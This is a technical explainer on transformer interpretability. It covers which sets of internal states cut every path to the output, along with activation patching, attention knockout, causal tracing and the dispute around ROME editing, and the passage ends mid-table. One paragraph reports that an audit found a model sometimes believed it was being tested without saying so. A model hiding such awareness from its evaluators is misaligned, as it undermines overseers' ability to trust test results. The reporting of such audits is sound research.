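# Cuts over token positions as well as layers in transformer language models

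## Layers, token positions and the paths between them

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It computes many intermediate vectors along the way. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks arrive at their outputs, often pick out a few of these vectors and describe the information in them. A set of these vectors is a *cut* if every path from the input to the output passes through at least one of them, and only a cut accounts for everything the output depends on. Choosing a cut in a transformer involves token positions as well as layers, because the model has a separate vector for each token at every layer and information moves from earlier tokens to later ones between layers. In a network with a single vector per layer, choosing a layer would be enough.

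### The grid of cells

A decoder-only transformer, the usual architecture, can be pictured as a grid, with token positions running left to right in text order and layers running bottom to top. Each *cell* of the grid is one vector, the model's state at one position and one layer. The bottom row, layer 0, holds the embeddings, which depend only on the token and, in some models, its position. Each of the L blocks above it computes a new row from the row below, and layer L is the output of the last block. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) analyzes two models: a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 blocks, and GPT-J, with six billion parameters and 28 blocks.

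A block adds to the state below it and does not overwrite it. In the notation of Geva and colleagues, slightly adapted,

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where x(i, ℓ) is the state at position i and layer ℓ, a is the output of the block's attention part and m the output of its MLP. Each column of the grid is therefore a running sum, the *residual stream*, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel between layers. Whatever one block writes into it stays there for all later blocks, unless one of them cancels it.

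The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) takes the vector at one position and adds its output to that same vector. It can add facts about France to the vector for "France", but it cannot pass them to the next word.

Only attention moves information between token positions. Each block contains several attention heads, and each head multiplies every state in the row below by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query represents the information a token needs, the key what it has to offer, and the value the content it contributes (*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, 2026). To update position i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each position and uses the softmax function to turn these scores into positive weights that sum to one. It then adds up the values with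 those weights and writes the result into the stream at i. Elhage and colleagues stress that where the content comes from, which queries and keys determine, is separable from what the content is, which values determine.

A decoder-only model also has a *causal mask*. Before the softmax, it adds minus infinity to the score of every position to the right of i, which makes their weights zero. A cell at position i and layer ℓ thus depends directly only on the cells at layer ℓ−1 in positions up to and including i. On the grid, information moves straight up or up and to the right. The prediction for the token after the prompt comes from the top cell of the last column, called the *readout*. One more matrix turns the readout into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

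Because of the mask, no column depends on anything to its right, so adding a token at the end leaves all the earlier cells unchanged. The model can therefore process the prompt once, store the keys and values of every position at every layer, and then compute only the newest column at each step. This store is called the *key-value cache*. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes it as "write-once per token and read-forever" and gives its size for Meta's Llama-3-70B as 0.33 MB per token, or about 3.3 GB for a prompt of ten thousand tokens. The keys and values are linear projections of the states (*InfoFlow KV*, 2026), so a later position can access earlier states only through these projections, though it can do so at every layer. During generation, the prompt can influence the next word only through this cache and the identity of the newest token.

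### From "France" to the last position

If each word is one token, the prompt "The capital of France is" fills five columns of the grid, and the model must produce the answer, presumably "Paris", at the top of the fifth. At layer 0 that column contains only the word "is", so any information about France must reach it by attention from column four.

Information from the "France" position can cross in any block. If it crosses in block 3, the head reads the "France" state at layer 2, which two blocks have had a chance to enrich. If it crosses in block 20, the head reads the state at layer 19, which may be much richer. The crossing need not happen in just one block, since heads in different blocks can each carry part of the information or duplicate it. Only the top cell in the "France" column plays no part in this prediction, because no block remains to read it.

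Word order also limits what each column can contain. The columns for "The", "capital" and "of" are to the left of "France", so the mask prevents them from containing any information from "France" at any layer. The "France" column can use information from "capital". The architecture therefore allows the model either to work out "Paris" in the "France" column and copy it to the last position, or to collect "capital" and "France" separately at the last position and combine them there. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", an example from Geva and colleagues, the relation comes after the subject, so the subject's column cannot depend on which relation the prompt goes on to name.

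The short prompt has no token between "France" and the final token, so every route from one to the other makes a single crossing. A longer version, "The capital of France is the city of", has three tokens in between, and each can receive information from "France" and pass it on. The table shows two routes through a toy model with four blocks, a direct one (route A) and one that goes through "city" (route B).

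| Layer | The | capital | of | France | is | the | city | of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | | | | | | | | A, B |
| 3 | | | | | | | B | A |
| 2 | | | | A | | | B | |
| 1 | | | | A, B | | | | |
| 0 | | | | A, B | | | | |

A path from the "France" embedding to the readout has to cover four positions in L blocks, and at each block it either stays in its column or jumps right. There are "L + 3 choose 4" such paths, which gives 35 for the toy model and 31,465 for the 28 blocks of GPT-J. Only 28 of the GPT-J paths are direct. This count does not include the choice of head within each block, and the great majority of these paths probably carry almost nothing in any given case. Still, the architecture permits all of them, and finding out which ones matter takes experiments.

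Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with attention and no MLPs. With the attention weights held fixed, the output of such a model is exactly a sum with one term for each end-to-end path. If the model has two layers of one head each, there is a term for the embedding that goes straight to the output, a term for each head alone, and a term for the second head acting on what the first one moved. They call this last combination a virtual attention head, and route B is an example. MLPs are nonlinear, so the output of a full model no longer splits into separate terms, but changing the start of a path may still change its end.

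An indirect route also need not carry content all the way. If the column for "city" takes in information from "France", the key at "city" may change, and with it the weight that the last position gives to "city". The first transfer then affects where a later head reads from, which is harder to trace than a fact passed from token to token. Even within a single column, more than one set of layers may be able to produce the same result. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, report that for most of the facts they examined, at least one alternative set of layers could retrieve the fact.

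### Copying a state and blocking a read

Researchers find out which cells and routes matter by interfering with a run. Most of the evidence comes from two operations.

*Activation patching* copies a state from one run into another. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" (the *base run*) and on "The capital of Italy is" (the *source run*). She then repeats the base run, replaces the state at a chosen cell with the one from the source run, lets the model recompute everything downstream, and measures how far the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". A convenient measure is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) defines the *total effect*, T, as the change in this difference when the source prompt replaces the whole base prompt, and uses T as the unit for everything else.

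Copying the "Italy" state into the "France" column at layer 0 has an effect of exactly T, because the two prompts differ nowhere else. Copying it at layer L has zero effect, because no later computation uses it. The effect must fall somewhere between these layers, depending on how much of the difference has already moved from that column to the last position.

The replacement can be a state from one particular source run, but Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, also list averages over many runs, vectors of zeros, and states from a run on a noisy version of the input. They caution that zeros and noise can push the model into states unlike those it normally produces, so the result may reflect that disruption more than the original computation.

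*Attention knockout*, which Geva and colleagues introduced under that name, cuts a connection between token positions without editing the states themselves. As in the causal mask, the researcher adds minus infinity to the score between a later position and an earlier one, for every head in the chosen blocks, so that the later position takes nothing from the earlier one there. The remaining weights must still sum to one, so they go up a little. If the probability of "Paris" falls sharply, something important was passing through that connection. Geva and colleagues distinguish knockout, which tests where information travels, from methods that restore states to find where information is located.

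Information can cross in any block, so knocking out attention between two positions in a single block may have little effect even when the connection matters. Geva and colleagues therefore knocked it out in several consecutive blocks at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Even a knockout in every block removes only the direct paths. In the longer prompt, preventing the last position from ever attending to "France" removes 28 paths in GPT-J and leaves the other 31,437 open.

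### Summaries of internal states

Patching and knockout show that a state or connection matters, but they do not give the state's content in readable form. Summaries do this by translating one or more internal states into something a person can understand.

The oldest kind is the *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as whether a review is favourable, from the state in a cell. A *feature list* typically comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a state as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to something a person can recognise. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate state to see which tokens score highest.

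More recent methods produce prose. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that takes one or more state vectors and a question in ordinary words, and answers the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models. One turns a single state from a middle-to-late layer into a written description, and the other is trained to rebuild the state from the description alone. The rebuilt states account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance of the originals.

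Anthropic used such descriptions in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where they indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. If the description of one cell doesn't mention a test, the model may not represent one, or the description may have left it out, since it captures only part of the state. The information may also be in another cell and reach the output by a path that bypasses the one under study. A better description would fix the omission, but it would not reveal information that bypasses the cell. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are aware of this problem. When they edited the model's apparent plan for a rhyme at one position, the edit worked only about half the time, and one explanation they offered was that the plan might be "diffuse across tokens".

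The opposite error is also possible. Ferrando and colleagues point out that an accurate probe shows that a property correlates with the state, but the model may not use that property. Patching can help because it tests whether the model does.

Taking a whole layer is safe because every path passes through every row of the grid. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying all the cells of one row gives exactly T, provided that each block takes input only from the row below it. But a row has one vector per token, so explaining one answer to a long prompt could mean reading ten thousand descriptions, which is impractical. The readout is a single cell and also suffices, but the computation is over by then. In practice, researchers describe a few cells in the middle of the grid. When can a set of states smaller than a whole layer stand for the computation, and what does a reader of those states miss when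 it cannot?

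## Theory: which sets of states cut every path to the output

A cut that leaves out the readout needs at least one cell in every column of the grid. This is because each column has a path that stays in it up to layer L−1 and then goes through the final block to the readout at the last position. Only a cell in that column or the readout can block this path. A middle-layer state at a single position is therefore not a cut for a prompt of two or more tokens, and neither is any set without the readout that skips a position. The only exceptions are comparisons between prompts that share some of their words.

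One cell in every column is not enough either, because the layers of the chosen cells have to fit together in a particular way.

### How researchers define a cut

Tanyel and Ayvaz define a cut relative to a pair of prompts, a base and a source. A set of cells is a cut for the pair if the output depends only on the states in those cells and on inputs that both runs share, namely the weights, the position indices and the attention mask. A *complete cut* is either all positions of one layer or the readout. A *partial cut* is a proper part of a layer that is not itself a cut. Their example is a single position at one layer, which most published maps of patching effects use. *Partial cut* can also describe any set of cells that some paths avoid, even if the cells are in different layers.

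Their proof that patching a complete cut gives exactly T is short. Let h be the states in the cut during the base run, h′ the states in the same cells during the source run, and r everything that the two runs share. The output of the base run is then some function F(h, r), and the output of the source run is F(h′, r). A researcher who copies the source states into the base run gets F(h′, r), which is the source run's own output. With G(C) for the effect of copying all the states in C,

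G(C) = F(h′, r) − F(h, r) = T

Nothing here depends on the cells forming a layer, so the identity holds for every set that meets the general definition.

Ensuring that the two runs share everything outside the cut is harder. For a whole layer, Tanyel and Ayvaz require prompts of the same length whose positions line up. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of the Netherlands is" differ in length, so some cells in one run have no counterpart in the other. They also require each block to read only the row below. If block 20 could also fetch keys and values from layer 5, that path would bypass a patch at layer 15. The conditions are easy to meet for the readout, since only a final normalisation, the output matrix and, in some models, a cap on the logits come after it.

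Tanyel and Ayvaz also verified the identity in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They assumed in the formal proof that the output depends on the input only through the cut, so the proof confirms only the algebra. Whether a particular model satisfies this assumption depends on its architecture.

At a partial cut, G and T have no fixed relation. Suppose two positions at one layer hold the numbers u and v, which are both 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run, and the output is 3u − v. Then T is 2, but copying only u changes the output by 3, and copying only v changes it by −1. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a real model in which patching two word positions moved the output about a fifth further than T. Even an effect of exactly T doesn't prove that the patched states cut every path, because the remaining paths may cancel each other or have no effect for that pair of prompts.

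Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, arrive at the same sets by way of a different question, namely when a network can be said to contain a model of the world. They split the network's function f from inputs X to outputs Y into two steps,

X → Z → Y

so that the output depends on the input only through the intermediate space Z. In a transformer, Z can be the states of all tokens at any one layer, or the last token's state alone at the last layer. They point out that one has to take Z after the block has added its output to the residual stream. The output of an MLP on its own is not a cut, because the running sum carries everything else past it.

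Their framework also includes summaries. A summary M is what a simple function g, such as a linear probe, extracts from Z, and M is *causally complete* if it determines the output by itself. Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find a causally complete summary inside ChatGPT. A probe on the last token is a function g that first discards the states of all the other tokens. It can therefore lose information both when it drops those states and when it reduces the remaining one to a label.

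### The same idea in causal mediation

Causal mediation analysis is an older method for measuring how much of the effect of X on Y passes through an intermediate Z. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows how it applies to neural networks, and the later journal version, *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, revises some of the definitions.

In the journal version, the *indirect effect* through Z is the change in the output when the input stays at its base value and Z takes its source value. This is the same intervention as activation patching. The *direct effect* is the change in the output when the input takes its source value and Z stays at its base value. If the indirect effect equals the total effect, Z *completely mediates* the effect of the input. A cut completely mediates the effect for every pair of inputs it applies to, and the direct effect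 around it is zero.

The 2023 version measures the indirect effect by starting with the source run, restoring the base states at Z, and measuring how much of the output change disappears. At a cut, this gives the same result as inserting the source states into the base run, because every path that carries the change to the output passes through Z. At a partial cut, the two measurements can give opposite answers. Suppose the output is u × v, where both numbers are 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run. Copying only u into the base run leaves the output at 0, because v is still 0, so u appears irrelevant. Restoring only u to 0 in the source run removes the whole output change, so u appears to account for all of it.

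### Cuts that span several layers

A cut can include cells from different rows. A set with one cell in each column, where the last column's cell is below layer L, blocks every path exactly when the layer of the chosen cell never decreases from left to right. This rule follows from elementary reasoning about the grid and is not a published theorem.

Two tokens and two blocks are enough to show which sets of states cut every path to the output. If (i, l) is the state at position i and layer l, the readout is (2, 2), and only three paths lead to it.

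| Path | {(1,0), (2,1)} | {(1,1), (2,0)} | {(1,1), (2,1)} |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) → (1,1) → (2,2) | blocked at (1,0) | blocked at (1,1) | blocked at (1,1) |
| (1,0) → (2,1) → (2,2) | meets both cells | escapes | blocked at (2,1) |
| (2,0) → (2,1) → (2,2) | blocked at (2,1) | blocked at (2,0) | blocked at (2,1) |

Each cell is written as (position, layer). The set {(1,0), (2,1)}, in which the chosen layer rises from 0 to 1, is a cut. If the chosen layer instead falls from 1 to 0, as in {(1,1), (2,0)}, the set is not a cut, because information can move from (1,0) to (2,1) without passing through either chosen cell.

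The proof for grids of any size follows the same pattern. Suppose the chosen layer never falls from left to right. Every path starts at or below the chosen cell of its column and ends above the chosen cell of the last column, so it must cross from one side to the other in some block. Suppose it crosses by going from column j at layer ℓ−1 to column i at layer ℓ, where i is j or a column to its right. Then the chosen layer is at least ℓ−1 in column j and at most ℓ−1 in column i. Since the chosen layer doesn't fall between j and i, both must be exactly ℓ−1. The path was therefore in the chosen cell of column j just before it crossed.

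Now suppose the chosen layer falls, so that some column j has a higher chosen cell than a column i to its right. A path can climb column j as far as the layer of i's chosen cell, which is still below j's own, and cross to column i in the next block. It arrives just above the chosen cell and can go on to the readout. (If j's chosen cell is in the top row, the path can go straight from column j to the readout in the final block.)

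Every cut that excludes the readout contains one of these staircases, so any extra cells are unnecessary. Suppose a cut needed two cells in the same column. Then some path U meets the cut only at the upper cell, and some path V meets it only at the lower one. At the lower cell's layer, U is still to the left of the column. One layer up, V is in the column or to its right. An attention edge therefore connects U to V between these two layers. The path that follows U up to this edge and V after it avoids the whole set, so the set was not a cut.

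A researcher might well choose a pair of states whose layers are in the wrong order for a cut. In "The capital of France is", she might look at the "France" column at layer 20, expecting it to need many layers to retrieve facts about France, and at the last position at layer 10, hoping to catch the answer early. Even if she adds the embeddings of the first three words, these states are not a cut, because information can cross from "France" to the last position in blocks 11 to 20, leaving the "France" column before layer 20 and reaching the last column after layer 10. If she exchanges the layers, taking "France" at 10 and the last position at 20, the two states and the three embeddings form a cut. For this prompt, GPT-J has nearly 20 million ways to choose one cell per column with the last cell below the top, and only about one in a hundred is a cut.

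### Adding up effects over a cut

In the table, the path (1,0) → (2,1) → (2,2) meets the cut {(1,0), (2,1)} twice. Patching both states from the source run still changes the output by exactly T, because the later cell is set to its source value regardless of its input from the earlier one. But the double crossing matters when a researcher wants to divide the total effect among the cells.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore requires that all causal influence from the source to the target pass through a complete cut, and that no member of the cut be downstream of another. By elementary reasoning again, only whole layers and the readout meet both conditions. Two cells in the same column cannot both belong, because the lower one feeds the upper one. A cut without the readout must then have exactly one cell per column, and the layer of that cell cannot fall from left to right.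 It cannot rise either, because attention could then carry information from the lower cell on the left into the column on the right and up to the higher cell. So all the cells are in one row. If the cut contains the readout, every other cell that can affect the output is upstream of it, so the readout must be the only member. Tanyel and Ayvaz list the same two kinds of complete cut, although they never require members to be independent of one another.

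*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* needs the second condition because of the way its experiments work. The researchers add a vector that represents a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream of Google's Gemma3-27B, usually at layer 37, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. They want to know which internal features carry the effect of the injection to the answer. Let s be the strength of the injected vector and y a measure of the answer, such as the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". For one layer,

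dy/ds = Σ (∂y/∂A)(∂A/∂s) + Σ (∂y/∂x)(∂e/∂s)

The first sum runs over all sparse-autoencoder features and all positions, and A is the activation of one feature at one position. Each term multiplies the rate at which the injection changes the feature by the rate at which the feature changes the answer. In the second sum, which runs over positions, x is the state and e is the part of it that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The features alone are not a cut, even when they cover every position, because e can also influence the answer.

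The formula gives wrong totals when one member is downstream of another. In the example with two tokens and two blocks, suppose each state is a single number. The state at (1,0) is s and doesn't change as it moves up its column. Block 1 adds 2s to the second column and block 2 adds another s, so the output grows by 3 for each unit of s.

- In layer 0, the cell (1,0) contributes 3 and (2,0) contributes nothing, for a total of 3.
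- In layer 1, the cell (1,1) contributes 1 and (2,1) contributes 2, again for a total of 3.
- In the staircase {(1,0), (2,1)}, the cells contribute 3 and 2, for a total of 5.

The surplus of 2 comes from the one path that runs through both cells. Summing over every layer overcounts even more, because each of the three rows accounts for the whole effect, giving a total of 9. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* therefore sums over a single cut rather than all layers. If each cell's influence were computed while holding the other cells of the cut fixed, the cell (1,0) would contribute 1 and the staircase's total would be correct, at 3. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing these rates, doesn't hold the other cells fixed.

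The same caution applies to layer-by-layer comparisons. The MLP at layer 45 stands out when the contributions of MLP features are totaled within each layer. But a layer's MLP outputs are not a cut, because the residual stream bypasses them and the MLPs of later layers are downstream of earlier ones. A large total shows that much of the effect passes through that MLP, but the totals of different layers don't have to add up to the whole effect.

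Rates of change describe small changes, but an injection or a change of prompt is large. For injections, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* adds up the products over all strengths from zero to the one in use and divides by the total change in y. This gives each feature a share, and the shares over a complete cut, together with those of the reconstruction errors, sum to one. In the earlier example, if u and v both equal s as s goes from 0 to 1, each contributes to the product u × v at rate s, which adds up to one half over the whole range. This is a reasonable way to share the credit, but it differs from a patching effect, since copying either number alone into the base run had no effect.

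Researchers who swap prompts can do something similar. To first order, according to Tanyel and Ayvaz, patching a set of positions has the effect

T ≈ Σ w(i) · Δ(i)

when the set is a whole layer. Here Δ(i) is the source state minus the base state at position i, and w(i) is the gradient of the output, taken halfway between the two states. If the output were a linear function of the states in the row, the sum would be exact and the separate patching effects of the positions would add up to T, as they do in the example 3u − v. At the readout, where the row reduces to one cell, Tanyel and Ayvaz found this kind of estimate to be within 0.05 to 3.8 per cent of T, as a median for each of thirteen models. A fourteenth, Gemma-2-9B, which caps its logits, fit less well. The approximation is probably worse in the middle of the network, where many nonlinear blocks still follow.

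### Cutting between positions

No set of cells can separate what the last position already contains at layer 20 from what it takes in from other positions after that layer. A whole layer doesn't divide the two, and a staircase counts some paths twice. The cut therefore has to include *attention reads*, the transfers of keys and values from an earlier position to a later one within a single block.

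One such set consists of the last position's state at some layer c, together with everything the last position reads from earlier positions in the blocks above c. Every path to the output crosses this set exactly once. Information that enters the last position stays there, because no later position can read it. A path that starts at the last position, or enters it in block c or earlier, therefore passes through the state at layer c and uses none of the later reads. A path that enters in a block above c uses exactly one of those reads and never passes through the state at layer c.

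Patching both parts gives T. The researcher replaces the last position's state at layer c with the source state and, in each later block, gives that position the source run's keys and values for all earlier positions. In block c+1, the query, keys and values then all match those in the source run, so the attention output does too. The MLP therefore receives the same input and adds the same update, so the state at layer c+1 also matches the source state. The same argument applies to each later block up to the readout.

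Each value of c gives a different cut. At c = L, the set contains only the readout. At c = 0, it consists of the last token's embedding and the key-value cache of all earlier positions. Raising c by one layer removes one block's reads from the set, because the cell's value now includes what those reads contributed. For "The capital of France is" in GPT-J with c = 20, the set contains one state and 32 reads, since the last position can read from four earlier positions in each of eight blocks.

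Even a fully accurate description of the last position at layer 20 leaves out those 32 reads. Attention knockout can remove them to test how much they matter.

The same construction works at any boundary between positions. In "The capital of France is the city of", the boundary could be just after "France". The cut is then all the cells to the right of the boundary at layer c, plus all the reads that cross the boundary in later blocks. If the source prompt differs only in the country and c is 0, the cells to the right are the embeddings of "is the city of", which are the same in both runs. The reads across the boundary then give T by themselves.

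Earlier work has treated connections as things to intervene on. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines a component's direct effect as its effect on the output when all other components keep their original values. It observes that only components at the same token position as the output can have a direct effect, since components at other positions must act through attention. Path patching works on one connection at a time, and Geiger and colleagues describe it as a form of repeated patching. The researcher gives a "sender" its source value, optionally holds other components at their base values, and records the resulting value of a "receiver". She then inserts only that value into a fresh base run, so the sender's effect cannot spread by other routes. For an attention read, the sender is a state at an earlier position and the receiver is the attention output at the later one.

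The effects of single reads don't have to add up to T, even though every path crosses the set exactly once. The reads of one block share a softmax, so a new key that draws attention to "France" takes attention away from "capital".

This kind of leak matters in an experiment on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. A probe can recover the state of the board from the model's internal states. To change the model's next move, researchers edited the board in the last token's state at several layers, one after another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the edited cells don't form a cut, since the unedited earlier positions still hold the old board and can pass it on to later layers. They interpret the experiment as a series of edits to different whole-layer cuts, with each edit changing only part of its layer.

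The edited cells do not cut every path to the output, because they miss whatever the last position reads above the highest edited layer. If the researchers had replaced entire states, only the highest edit would have mattered, because it would have overwritten the lower ones and no other column reads from that column. But they changed only the part of each state that represents the board. Repeating the edit can therefore help, because each new edit corrects what the earlier positions have brought back since the previous one.

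### Which output and which prompts

Whether a set is a cut also depends on the output. All the prompt's cells at layer 15 are a complete cut for the next token, but not for the token after it. Suppose a researcher copies these cells from "The capital of Italy is" into a run on "The capital of France is". The next token will be exactly what the Italy prompt would have produced, presumably "Rome". To predict the token after that, the model adds a column for "Rome". Blocks 1 to 15 in this column read the prompt at layers 0 to 14, which still hold states from the France prompt, while blocks from 16 onwards read states that come from the Italy prompt. The second token therefore depends on both prompts.

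The staircase rule gives the same result. A new token enters the grid at layer 0, so its column is cut there unless the researcher patches that column too. Since the chosen layer must not decrease from left to right, every earlier column must also be cut at layer 0, which amounts to replacing the prompt. The researcher can also cover later tokens by extending the layer 15 patch to each new column as it appears, or by replacing the whole prompt's stored keys and values at every layer, as experiments on the key-value cache do.

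Whether a set of states is a cut also depends on where the change starts. When researchers inject a vector at layer 37, a row at layer 20 cannot intercept its effect, although the same row is a cut for a change of prompt.

A cut can be smaller when the two prompts begin with the same tokens. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" share their first three tokens, so their first three columns are identical and copying them would change nothing. Two cells are enough for this pair, one in the country's column and one in the last column, as long as the cell in the last column is at the same layer as the country's cell or a higher one. Tanyel and Ayvaz also leave out such columns, and their map of a movie review omits every word before "sweet", the first word to change.

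If only the final token changes, a single cell is a cut, which is the exception to the requirement of one cell per column. For "The capital of France" and "The capital of Italy", the last position's state gives exactly T at every layer from 0 to L. The last position can still read "capital" in every later block, but it reads the same thing in both runs, so the comparison does not measure the effect of reading it. The result therefore does not show that the state at "France" contains everything the model uses to answer. If the source prompt is "The currency of France", the same cell at layer 5 is no longer a cut, because later blocks still read "capital" from the base run. A cut for one pair accounts only for the difference between two outputs, and a set has to be a cut for every pair to account for the output itself.

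The two versions of the mediation paper differ on this point. Geiger and colleagues claim in 2023 only that if the input can affect the output through Z alone, then Z completely mediates the change from one input to another. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the two statements equivalent. But complete mediation for a single pair of prompts does not imply that the input affects the output through Z alone. For example, the cell at "France" completely mediates the change from France to Italy, but "capital" reaches the output by another route. If the equality held for every pair of prompts, it would show that the output depends on the prompt only through Z, at least for the states that real prompts produce.

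## Experiments that copy states at chosen layers and positions

Most published patching experiments copy the state at one position and one layer. Researchers have to measure the effect of such a partial cut because it has no fixed relation to T.

### From one copied cell to a map

The experiment needs two prompts that line up word for word but lead to different answers. Tanyel and Ayvaz use a short movie review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", followed by "Conclusion: This movie is", where the expected answer is "great". A second version replaces the adjective and verb with negative ones, so the expected answer is "terrible". They patch one cell at a time, as in the example with France and Italy, always copying from the same layer and the matching position, and divide the change in the logit difference by T. A result of 0 means the copy left the logit difference unchanged,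 and 1 means it changed the difference as much as replacing the whole prompt would. Repeating this for every layer and position and averaging over many pairs gives a map of effects over the grid.

A full map for a 15-token prompt in a 24-layer model takes 360 patched runs per pair. The difference between the two answers' logits is a convenient measure because anything that raises both equally, such as a general push towards adjectives, cancels out.

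The architecture determines some of the map's values before the experiment is run. They are zero to the left of the first changed word, T at the top of the last column, and zero at the top of every other column. Only the other values have to be measured.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced maps of this kind under the name *causal tracing*. They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, the 48-block model described earlier, recalls a fact such as which city the Space Needle is in. Instead of writing a second prompt, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, and then restored one clean state at a time. The noisy run is the base run and the clean run is the source. Their positions line up because both runs contain the same tokens in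 the same order.

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent, and Meng and colleagues give T as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state had a large effect in two regions. One was an "early site" in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring the state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. In an appendix, however, they give the restored probability as 15.0 per cent, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points. The other was a "late site" in the top layers at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues, like Tanyel and Ayvaz, number the first block's output as layer 0, so layer 15 in their numbering is row 16 of the grid.

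The late site has to exist because it leads into the readout. Part of the early site's shape also follows from the architecture. "Space Needle" spans several tokens, so at layer 0 the cell at the last one contains only a fragment of the name. Attention can then bring in the rest, and later blocks can pass the information on to the end of the prompt. The effect in that column should therefore rise and then fall, even if the model only assembles the name there.

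Meng and colleagues recovered up to 6.6 points by restoring the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs at the last subject token, against 1.6 for ten attention outputs at the same token. When they restored a low-layer state but held the MLPs above it at their noisy values, most of its effect disappeared, while states in higher layers kept theirs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

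Individual facts differ considerably from the averages. With the best layer chosen for each fact, restoring a single state at the last subject token raises the answer's probability to 19.5 per cent, recovering more than half of what the noise removed. For some facts, the last subject token hardly matters. The decisive state for predicting the maker of "Windows Media Player" was at "Windows", and the prediction of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters did not depend on "Electric".

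*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports both sites in four models, including LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. In GPT-2, the causal mask makes the last subject token the first position with access to the whole name. LLaDA and Dream have attention in both directions, so a causal mask cannot explain their early site. Dream may have inherited the pattern, since its training started from the weights of Qwen, a left-to-right model.

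### The dispute over what the maps locate

Meng and colleagues used their map to decide where to edit the model. Their method, ROME, makes a small change to the weights of one MLP so that the subject's vector retrieves a new fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the map showed where the fact was stored.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this inference one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each through the MLP layers, and used ROME to overwrite each fact at several layers. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work better at a layer where the fact has a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer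 alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

These correlations need careful interpretation because there was little failure to explain. The average edit achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. That success also counts against the original inference, because the edits overwrote many facts whose largest tracing effects were outside the layers that ROME and its successor edit.

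An edit puts a new vector into the subject's column and works if later blocks read that vector, even if the old fact came from a different layer. The tracing map can therefore be right about the flow of information and still be a poor guide to editing. Hase and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to localise information. When they changed the editing task to resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the true answer anyway, tracing effects did predict editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer remained a far better predictor.

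The noise itself is also disputed. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that replacing a state can do damage by deleting information the model needs or by inserting misleading information, which they call *spoofing*. For example, the model may process a noisy "Space Needle" as some other subject. To reduce spoofing, they replace the state with a constant vector trained to do as little damage as possible. The vector is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about the particular subject.

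They then redrew the tracing map for GPT-2 XL with such a constant in place of the noise. On held-out prompts, the constant lowered the right answer's probability from 30.6 to 8.7 per cent, while noise lowered it to 12.3 per cent. Recovery was also concentrated in fewer layers. Restoring the outputs of attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, whereas the best window of five layers under noise recovered 20.2 per cent. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 7.0 per cent with noise and 1.7 per cent with the constant.

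Li and Janson confirm that attention brings important information to the last token in the upper layers, and their results suggest that noise had caused some of the effect to be attributed to layers that do little. Their peaks are probably a best case, because they train the constant separately for each component under test to make the recovery as complete as possible.

### Two positions that depend on each other

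Copying one cell at a time has a more basic limit, which no choice of noise or constant can remove. Suppose the output depends on two positions in one layer, whose states are the numbers u and v. Both are 0 in a corrupted run and 1 in a clean run, and T is 1. The table compares three ways the output might depend on u and v. Since the two are interchangeable, copying v alone gives the same results as copying u alone.

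| Output | Clean u copied into the corrupted run | Clean u and v copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted u copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both: u × v | 0 | 1 | −1 |
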